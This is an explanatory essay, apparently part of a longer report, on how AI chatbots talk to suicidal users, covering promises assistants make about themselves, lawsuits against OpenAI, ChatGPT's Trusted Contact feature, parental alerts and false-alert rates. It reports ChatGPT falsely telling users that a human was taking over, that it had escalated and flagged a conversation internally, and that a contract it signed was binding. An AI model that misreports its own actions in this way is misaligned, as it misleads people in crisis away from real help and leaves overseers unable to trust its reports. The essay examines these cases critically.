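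The adult doesn't have to be her mother. The assistant should ask whether Priya is afraid of disappointing her mother or afraid of her mother herself before suggesting that she go downstairs. If home isn't safe, it's better to start with a teacher, a school nurse or a children's helpline. If Priya picks her aunt but doesn't know how to begin, the assistant can offer her a first message: "I've been having thoughts about killing myself and I'm scared. Can you ring me now?" If she might act tonight and her aunt doesn't answer, she should go to the nearest safe adult or call emergency services.

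## Promises the assistant makes about itself

An assistant that declines to promise secrecy can easily soften the refusal with a different promise, such as "I'll stay with you" or "I'll check on you tomorrow". A friend might say the same things and mean them, but whether they are true when an assistant says them depends mostly on what the company has built.

| Promise | What would have to be true | What current products have |
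|---|---|---|
| "I'll stay with you" | The user's next message gets through and the assistant answers it | Replies within seconds, but only when the user writes, and subject to message limits and outages |
| "I'll remember this" | The product saves the conversation and later chats can use it | Optional memory, which may keep only part of what the user said |
| "I'll check in tomorrow" | A scheduled message reaches the user, and someone acts if they don't answer | Scheduled tasks in some products, with nobody to notice silence |
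| "I'm getting a human" | A trained person is on duty and can join the chat or ring the user | Numbers and links that the user has to follow up |
| "I'll never leave you" | The model, the product and the company last as long as the user needs them | Nothing that could guarantee this |

### Staying, remembering and checking in

In 2025, Austin Gordon told ChatGPT that he still loved the girlfriend he had just left. ChatGPT replied, "You can keep talking to me, no matter what you do. I promise", according to 404 Media's coverage of a lawsuit over his later death by suicide. ChatGPT could not guarantee that, because OpenAI bans some users for what they do and a product can limit how many messages anyone sends. Anthropic instructs Claude to say that it doesn't know a user's message limit, so Claude cannot know whether the next message will get through.

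The model may also change during a conversation. Claude users can switch models, and OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models. A user in crisis might read "I'll stay with you" from one model and get the next reply from another. The new model can normally read the earlier messages, so the user may lose little, but the tone could shift just after the assistant promised to stay.

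Users can turn off memory in Claude's apps. ChatGPT's memory was on by default in GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), an amended complaint on behalf of a Canadian user. His lawyers allege that memory helped create the illusion of a confidant who understood him better than any human could. So a promise to remember may do harm even when the assistant can keep it. For a safety plan, the user's own copy is more dependable than the assistant's memory. The assistant can say, "I may not have this next time, so please save it on your phone now."

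It is becoming technically possible for assistants to check in on users. In 2024, ChatGPT appeared to message a user first, asking about their first week at high school, and OpenAI called it a glitch (Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to ChatGPT ‘Coming Alive’ Fears*). By October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) could tell ChatGPT to check for a software release every hour. An assistant with a scheduling tool might now be able to send a user "How was last night?" at nine in the morning.

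But a scheduled message would do little if the user didn't answer, because nobody would follow up, as the staff who phoned patients in the trials could. If the assistant schedules one, it should tell the user that nobody will notice if they don't reply. If it has no scheduling tool, it shouldn't mention checking in tomorrow, because someone who waits for a message that never comes may feel forgotten.

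### Why nobody can promise "always"

Brooks's complaint quotes another line, "I'll be here—same voice, same stillness, always ready", as typical of GPT-4o. His lawyers call it a promise of constant availability that no human could match, but OpenAI did not keep it. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew older models, so ChatGPT was still available but without the "same voice". Sam Altman then wrote that some people's attachment to particular models was "different and stronger" than to earlier technology, and called the sudden withdrawal a mistake.

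A company can also be sold, go out of business or close part of its service to some users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI, whose chatbots are often modelled on celebrities or fictional characters, announced an end to open-ended role-play for users under 18. If a character had told a 16-year-old "I'll never leave you", the company's decision could have broken that promise.

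Promises like this may also keep people talking. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Messages in which either side expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. The sample included only users who reported harm, and the affection could be a result of long conversations as well as a cause. Still, promising a lonely person company for ever gives them another reason to keep typing instead of waking a flatmate.

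Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over another death by suicide, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to promise vulnerable users "I am here with you" in order to foster dependence. Whatever a court decides about the design, the sentence is ambiguous. It is true in the sense that the assistant is answering, but a user may wrongly take it to mean that somebody is with them.

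### The human who was said to be taking over

A false promise of human help is more dangerous because it can change what the user does next. Zane Shamblin died by suicide in July 2025, at age 23. His parents sued OpenAI that November, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to cut himself off from his family and to end his life.

Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025), reporting for CNN, reviewed nearly 70 pages of Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from earlier months. In early July, after Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied, "i'm letting a human take over from here". It said this person was trained to support him and told him to "hang tight". When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said that it couldn't, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation got heavy.

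About three weeks later, on the night he died, ChatGPT again told him that a human would take over. His parents allege that the product appears to have no such function. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT did not give him a crisis line number that night until more than four hours into the conversation, after he had repeated his previous message.

McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's summary of the case, lists the false handoff among the family's grounds for claiming that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged the suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by one of the organisations representing the parents, says they were the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. The suit is now among the coordinated cases in San Francisco, and no court has ruled on it. OpenAI told CNN that the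 situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. It did not address the handoff message in that statement, but said an October 2025 update had made ChatGPT better at recognising distress and guiding people to real-world support.

The allegation that no handoff existed is plausible. When Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed companies' public policies seven months later, they knew of none that passed self-harm cases directly to a human helper. The source of the promise is less clear. If ChatGPT's explanation was right, OpenAI had put the promise into the product without staff to keep it. Otherwise, the model made up the handoff and then generated a false explanation for it. OpenAI would need to change the product's text in the first case and the model in the second.

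By the last night, he had been told that the handoff wasn't real, so he may not have waited for anyone. But the message could hardly have comforted him, and it took the place of a phone number that a real person would have answered.

### The report that OpenAI never received

Allan Brooks, the Canadian in the complaint about memory, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent about three weeks believing, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. His crisis involved delusion rather than suicide, but what ChatGPT told him at the end of it matters for anyone who asks an assistant to get help.

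After Google's Gemini told Brooks that the chance his discoveries were real was close to zero, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he demanded proof, it told him that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that OpenAI's safety teams would review the conversation manually. It also claimed that his expressions of distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually.

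Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, read more than a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that ChatGPT was so adamant that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed to him that it had not. According to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Adler also found that ChatGPT cannot tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Such a system may have flagged Brooks's conversation, but ChatGPT was guessing.

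OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. Brooks had also emailed OpenAI's support team himself, and his emails reached a person, which ChatGPT's reports never did. His complaint says that several emails went by before a person replied and acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler thought the support replies were mostly generic, with advice on personalisation settings.

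Brooks was sceptical and asked for evidence, but got a more detailed fiction. Asking for a more formal promise doesn't seem to help either. In Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, the plaintiff alleges that she asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential, and that it supplied an electronic signature and told her it was legally binding. A user can rely only on evidence from outside the assistant's replies, such as a task in the app's schedule or a counsellor's answer to a question.

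Futurism reports that Adler advises companies to stop misleading users about what their AI can do. In a crisis, that means an assistant should say it has taken an action only when the product has confirmed it. OpenAI's Trusted Contact can send a real alert for ChatGPT users who have set it up, but it does not bring a counsellor into the chat.

### The case for a comforting falsehood

Many people would lie to save a life, and it is fair to ask why an assistant shouldn't. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

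1. A suicidal crisis often passes, so getting someone through the next few hours may save their life.
2. A false statement, such as "a counsellor is on the way", could get them through those hours.
3. Nothing true that the assistant could say would work as well.
4. The harm done by the falsehood is smaller than a death.
5. So the assistant should say it.

The first premise is largely right, but it makes the second riskier than it looks. Someone who believes that a counsellor is coming has a reason not to ring a crisis line or wake their brother. They may spend the most dangerous hours waiting, then take the counsellor's absence as proof that nobody cares. The false claim also works only if the person believes it, and Shamblin questioned it at once. Nobody has tested how often such a claim calms people and how often it stops them from getting help.

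The third premise is weak in most cases, because crisis lines exist and the assistant can truthfully say so. Koko's software responded to people's fears about crisis services with facts, and more of those who replied to its follow-up said they had used a crisis service.

On the fourth, comparing one lie with one death is a mistake, because a model gives similar replies to many people and can't reliably tell which of them are close to acting. A rule that allowed it to lie when a life was at stake would have it lying to many people who were never going to act. Once that became known, users would also have less reason to believe it when it truthfully told them that a line was open.

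A person might be right to lie if they knew that nothing else would keep someone in crisis safe until their family got home, but an assistant in a chat almost never knows this.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants Claude to behave, treats honesty as part of being ethical, which generally takes priority over being helpful. It rules out even white lies, but lets Claude choose what to emphasise and put hard facts kindly. If a user asks "Is anyone coming?", Claude can begin with who would answer the phone now, as long as it doesn't leave the user thinking that somebody is on the way. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict its topics, but they can't stop it from directing someone to emergency services or giving basic safety information when a life is at risk, so a shop's refund bot should still give a suicidal customer a number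 to call.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for ChatGPT, says that by default models should not mislead users, either by saying something false or by withholding information that would change their understanding. If someone may be in imminent danger, the model should offer basic safety advice and encourage them to get human help. On suicide, as Kuznia and colleagues quote it, the model should "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and supply crisis resources.

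The Model Spec already existed when ChatGPT told Brooks and Shamblin that humans were involved, so a written rule is not enough. A company could test for the problem cheaply. Simulated users in crisis could ask "Have you told someone?" or "Is a person coming?", and staff could check every action the assistant claims against what the product can do.

### Promises that last one conversation

An honest assistant can still promise to keep answering for as long as the user keeps writing and the app allows it. It can also promise not to claim that it has called anyone when it hasn't, and to help with the next step before the conversation ends.

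Suppose Tomas, who has said he is suicidal, writes, "Don't go. Promise you'll be here all night." The assistant could reply, "I'll keep answering while you're writing to me, as long as the app keeps working. I can't sit with you, and I can't do anything if you stop writing, so I'd like someone to be there with you. Who's nearest?"

Tomas writes, "Can't you just send somebody?" The assistant should answer plainly, "No, I can't, so please don't wait for that. You can call or text 988 now to reach a trained counsellor. If you don't know how to start, you could text, 'I'm having thoughts of suicide and I'm on my own.' Will you send that while I'm still here?" If he says he is about to act, the assistant should tell him to call 911 immediately.

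This is about as close as an assistant without staff can come to a warm handoff, in which the first helper stays until the second joins and tells the second what the person has already said. The assistant can help Tomas write a short summary so that he doesn't have to start over. It can also ask him to say when a counsellor answers, and it should not assume that one has until he says so. Once he is talking to a counsellor, the assistant should stop asking questions, since he can't hold two conversations at once.

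### Ending without abandoning the person

Shamblin's parents want a court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm. His last conversation went on for more than four hours, and safeguards tend to weaken as conversations get longer. Brooks's lawyers add that OpenAI can already stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books. But in that example, ChatGPT refuses one request and the user can carry on talking.

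OpenAI had a stricter rule in 2022, when it trained ChatGPT to answer questions about self-harm with "I can't answer that", according to Kuznia and colleagues. Adam Raine's family now allege that the company twice relaxed its restrictions on such conversations before he died (Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*). If that is true, it is a reason to ask what the looser rules allowed, but silence would not necessarily have been safer. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be a harm. An automatic cut-off would have ended Tomas's chat the first time he was honest, and he might not have been honest again.

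An assistant can instead refuse to do anything that would help the user die, such as writing a goodbye note, and keep talking to them. But the conversation shouldn't last all night. If Tomas is still typing at four in the morning and nobody else knows he is in crisis, the assistant has become a substitute for the help he needs. It should keep asking who could be with him, and readily stop once someone is.

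Anthropic tells Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation, without asking them to stay or trying to draw out another message. This is a good rule against pressuring users to keep chatting, and it still allows a final sentence with a crisis number. It shouldn't prevent an urgent reply to a goodbye that sounds final, because telling someone to call emergency services now is not an attempt to prolong the conversation.

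A good last message tells the user what happens next and what the assistant won't do. Suppose Tomas's neighbour Ines has come round and he has said he'll ring his clinic when it opens. The assistant could write: "I'm glad Ines is there. Please tell her what you told me, and ask her to stay until you've spoken to the clinic. If it gets worse before then, call 988 together, or 911 if you might act on it. I won't be checking on you after this. You can write here again, but I may not remember tonight, so keep your plan on your phone."

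## Advance consent to alert another person

An assistant can't honestly promise to fetch someone, but a user can arrange beforehand for a message to reach a particular person. This consent, given while the user is calm, has to specify who may act, what triggers the action and how far it may go. It should also specify what happens if the user objects at that point, which is the hardest part to settle.

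### Advance directives and the Ulysses contract

Psychiatry has used advance consent for decades. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person with a mental health condition records, while well, which treatments they would want or refuse in a later crisis. *The effects of crisis plans for patients with psychotic and bipolar disorders* distinguishes this legally binding document from an advance agreement, which patient and clinician work out together. The joint crisis plan is a well-studied advance agreement. In the *CRIMSON* protocol, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) describe it as a statement of the patient's wishes for treatment, made with the clinical team and an independent facilitator.

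A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, is stricter than an ordinary directive, which applies when a person can no longer say what they want. People write a Ulysses contract because they expect to say the opposite of what they want now. The name comes from Homer's story, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the Sirens and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. Someone with bipolar disorder might similarly write, "If I stop sleeping and start giving my money away, take me to hospital, even if I say no."

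The trials have mixed results. In a British trial by Henderson and colleagues, joint crisis plans reduced involuntary admissions among outpatients with psychotic or bipolar disorders. According to *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, a later multicentre study of the same kind of plan did not replicate this result. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials of shared decision-making, a broader category that includes crisis plans. Two meta-analyses described in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* were more favourable, finding reductions of 25% and 23%.

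*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports significantly fewer compulsory admissions among patients whom peer workers had helped to write a directive. The trial followed patients at seven facilities in Lyon, Paris and Marseille for a year. The help may matter as much as the document, since lack of support is one of the main reasons people never complete a directive.

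Reducing compulsory admissions matters because about half of patients find them traumatic. But a plan could do this by making patients more willing to go into hospital voluntarily, without preventing any crises. The study most directly about self-harm is a trial by Borschmann and colleagues, summarised in *Crisis-focused psychosocial interventions for borderline personality disorder*. It recruited 88 people with borderline personality disorder, which often involves repeated self-harm. After six months, the odds of any self-harm were higher with a joint crisis plan (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 6.5), while the number of acts was lower (rate ratio 0.74, 0.34 to 1.63). Neither difference was significant, and both intervals are so wide that the trial provides almost no evidence on whether the plans prevent self-harm. About 74% of those with a plan used it during a crisis, and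 85% would recommend one.

None of these studies tested alerting a friend. They support the narrower point that people can still find decisions they made in a calm period useful in a bad one.

### Which self has authority?

The main objection to a Ulysses contract is that it lets a person's earlier self overrule their present self, who is the one taken to hospital despite refusing. Some philosophers argue that severe illness can change someone's values so much that the earlier self is in effect binding a different person. A more modest version of the objection is that people change their minds, so consent given months ago may be out of date.

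Defenders reply that the self who signed is better placed to judge, having often lived through several crises and seen how they ended, while the self in crisis may be unable to think beyond that night. Ignoring the directive also leaves the decision to the state of mind the person was trying to guard against. Scholten and colleagues analysed the views of stakeholders in three European countries and found support for Ulysses contracts and few or no worries about past and present selves. These findings are some evidence against the idea that people regard their own earlier wishes as a stranger's, though popularity doesn't refute a philosophical argument.

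The case for enforcing a Ulysses contract, in which a person agrees in advance to have a later refusal overridden, is strongest when that person has lost the capacity to decide. Many adults in a suicidal crisis still have that capacity, and an assistant can't assess it in a chat. A company that enforced these contracts would therefore sometimes overrule a competent adult. An alert restricts a person far less than a hospital admission does, so it needs less justification. But it can't be undone, because a sister who is told that her brother is suicidal will still know after the crisis has passed.

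### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's version of advance consent dates from May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) names one adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Until they do, the feature is inactive.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
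4. If it finds some, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers see a possible serious concern, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in. It contains no chat details or transcript.

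The warning before the review is the best part of the design. It lets the user tell the contact first, in their own words, and no user finds out afterwards that the company acted without telling them. OpenAI also promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if a user has seen no warning, none of their conversations have been sent for this review. A user who fears exposure may stop typing when the warning appears, as people do when they learn the limits of confidentiality.

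The sample notice gives the contact little information. It states that the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern" but leaves out whether they described a plan or a time. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises asking plainly about suicide. If the user doesn't answer, it advises the contact to try another way of reaching them, consider asking someone else who could check, and call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. It also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. That is fair to an untrained friend, but it means that nobody has a duty to respond. A contact who is asleep may read the message seven hours later, and OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service.

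### Withdrawing consent during a crisis

Users who consent in advance to Trusted Contact alerts can withdraw that consent at any time, including in a crisis, so their earlier decision doesn't bind them. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* tells users to open the settings, select "Remove" and confirm. It mentions no waiting period and no exception for someone whom the software has just flagged. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing the contact also stops an alert that reviewers are already considering.

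When a user removes a contact, the contact receives a brief notice. Users can rely on this notice to set up a weak Ulysses arrangement of their own. A user could tell their brother in advance, "If you get a message saying I've taken you off, ring me that day." The brother would then have a reason to call even though the software no longer had permission to alert him.

Changing the contact's details also interrupts the protection, because the user has to remove the person and invite them again, and the feature stays off until they accept. Contacts can leave by writing to OpenAI's support team, although OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says this may take up to a week. Someone who declines an invitation can't receive another from the same user. A user who sends an invitation without warning could therefore lose the chance to add the person they most wanted, which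 is a good reason to talk to them first.

### Use and results

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people have set up a contact. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson describing "good adoption" but gives no numbers from the company. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. When a colleague opened a new account and asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app, then corrected itself when the reporter insisted. The feature did not work in voice conversations at the time, though OpenAI said it was working on that.

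OpenAI's spokesperson added that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal during a conversation. This is late to seek advance consent, because the user is no longer calm and a contact who takes three days to accept can't receive an alert that night. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

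Some people who have had suicidal thoughts want this option. In focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside's organisation, members of its peer support groups asked for a way to choose someone to be alerted in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They already knew how much other people could help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, partly because people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

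If Lockman is right, simply comparing users with and without a contact would make the feature look more effective than it is, because users with a contact would already be less isolated. OpenAI could measure the effect better by showing the invitation to a random half of users in ordinary conversations and comparing outcomes between the two halves. There appear to be no public results on whether alerts lead to a check-in, let alone prevent suicide attempts.

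### Alerts to parents

Consent works differently on teenagers' accounts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and teenager link their accounts by invitation, and that safety alerts are then on by default, so the teenager agrees to the link without separately agreeing to the alerts. As with Trusted Contact, people review self-harm concerns before the parent is alerted, and the parent gets no transcript. Either can unlink at any time, but the parent is told if the teenager does.

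The link and its alerts end when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18. A young person who had relied on the alerts would then have to nominate a trusted contact and wait for them to accept. This gap in protection is predictable, and OpenAI could close it by offering the trusted contact feature in the message that announces the change.

Meta began a similar service in July 2026 for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that people check every conversation its software flags, and that the company will alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) similarly says that some false alarms are better than silence. Instagram was already alerting supervising parents to repeated searches for suicide-related terms, as Ortutay reported in *Instagram says it will notify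 parents if teens repeatedly search for terms*.

No other large AI company appears to let adults choose a person to be alerted. Meta was instead building a way to contact emergency services when anyone, adult or teenager, seemed at imminent risk in a conversation with its assistant. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in a year. Users don't have to nominate anyone, so the system could reach people who have nobody to name, but it also acts without asking them. Its mistakes can also do more harm. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can harm minority groups at higher risk of police violence, and that people wrongly rated high-risk may be harmed in the mental health system.

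### How many alerts would be wrong

If 15 in 10,000 users are at serious risk, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, only about one in eight flagged users will be at serious risk. Human review can improve that proportion, but it has a drawback. The table shows the results of both stages for a million weekly users. The accuracy figures here and in the table are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

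| Stage | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Share who are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by software | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Alert sent after strict review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |
| Alert sent after lenient review | 1,323 | 2,996 | 31% |

Strict reviewers who forward 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones raise the share of correct alerts from 12% to 71%. But no alert goes out for 285 people at risk, because the software never flagged 150 of them and the reviewers dismissed the flags for the other 135.

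The lenient reviewers send an alert when in doubt, as Meta has said it will. In this example they pass on 98% of the true flags and 30% of the false ones. They miss 177 people instead of 285, but send about 2,500 more false alerts, or 23 for each additional person at risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the effects of a false alert. A friend who rings unnecessarily loses ten minutes, but the harm may be much greater for a teenager whose angry father has just read the word "suicide", and who may never type anything honest again. Adults who nominate a contact have at least accepted the risk of a false alarm for themselves.

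Adoption matters more than any of these percentages. If one user in a hundred had a trusted contact, and people at risk were as likely as anyone else to have one, strict review would produce alerts for about 12 of the 1,500.

The workload also suggests that the real software is more selective than the invented one. One per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users is 9 million people. At the rates in the table, software would flag about 102,000 of them a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, which is not a small team. A stricter threshold would flag fewer people, but it would probably miss more of those at risk.

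### When the contact is the danger

Farah, a fictional user, named her husband as her trusted contact in June. By November she is afraid of him, and she tells ChatGPT that she has been thinking about killing herself. An alert would give him information he could use against her. If she removes him as her contact, he also gets a notice, though it doesn't mention suicide.

If the assistant suggests removing him, it should tell her that he'll be notified. It could write, "You can take him off under Settings, then Trusted contact. He'll get a short message saying he's been removed. Could that put you in danger tonight? And are you thinking of acting on those thoughts?" If the message might provoke him, she may want to get somewhere safe first, or plan the timing with a domestic abuse service. She can also call a crisis line about the suicidal thoughts, which doesn't set off ChatGPT's alert. If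 she is in immediate danger, from him or from herself, emergency help comes first.

Human review ought to help Farah, because a reviewer could hold back the alert after reading that she fears her contact. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether reviewers may do this. The question matters more for teenagers, who can't choose another adult to receive the alert instead of a parent. OpenAI could also let users remove a contact without notifying that person, but then the brother who had agreed to ring when he got a removal notice would never get one.

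### When the user wants the contact removed mid-crisis

When Callum was well, he named his brother as the person ChatGPT could alert in a crisis. Tonight ChatGPT has warned Callum that it may send an alert, and he writes, "Take him off. Now. How do I do it?"

Ulysses had himself bound for a situation like this, but Callum accepted a feature that he could switch off. If the assistant claimed not to know how to switch it off, or kept changing the subject until the reviewers had finished, it would be using deception to hold him to an agreement he never made. He would also have good reason to distrust its next suggestion, which might be a crisis line.

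The assistant can answer Callum and still raise its concern: "It's under Settings, then Trusted contact, then Remove. He'll get a note saying he's been removed, and I don't know whether removing him would stop an alert that's already being reviewed. You chose him when things were calmer, so can I ask what's changed? Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" If Callum says his brother has a newborn and needs to sleep, they could look for someone else who is awake. If Callum says he is about to act, the assistant should stop discussing settings and direct him to emergency help.

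A company could offer a stricter version in which users choose, when they sign up, to have any removal take effect after 24 hours. That would better respect the decision they made while calm, and some people who know their own crises would probably want it. But it would also stop Farah from removing an unsafe contact for a day. An exception for users who say that their contact is unsafe would protect her, but Callum could use it too by lying about his brother. Having to stop and tell that lie might still delay him enough to help. The option seems worth testing with people who ask for it, but a poor default for everyone else.

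### "Tell my sister if I talk like this again"

Hana, who has no contact set up, writes to an assistant at the end of a bad evening, "If I ever talk like this again, tell my sister." She has clearly given advance consent, but the assistant probably can't act on it. If it replies "I will", she may go into her next crisis believing that her sister knows. The same danger arises when an assistant falsely claims to have alerted someone.

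Some assistants can now send messages from a user's accounts, which makes Hana's request harder to answer. If an assistant noted her instruction and emailed her sister a month later, it would skip nearly all the safeguards that make Trusted Contact tolerable. Her sister would not have agreed to the role, no person would have checked the conversation, and a remark about a sad film might trigger the email. If Hana wants a message sent tonight, the assistant can help her write it and send it once she approves the wording.

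Hana's request is a good one, but the assistant is the wrong one to ask. It could reply, "I can't promise that. I may not remember tonight, and I can't watch out for you. Your sister could do some of this if you asked her. Do you want to text her now?" They might settle on a text that says, "I've been having suicidal thoughts. If I text you 'bad one', please ring me, and come over if I don't pick up." Her sister can say yes tonight, ask what a bad one looks like, and save the number of a neighbour who has a key.

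If Hana is an adult and uses ChatGPT, the assistant can also tell her about Trusted Contact and explain that it won't work until her sister accepts. She should check the settings herself to see whether it is on, because ChatGPT has told one new user that the feature didn't exist.
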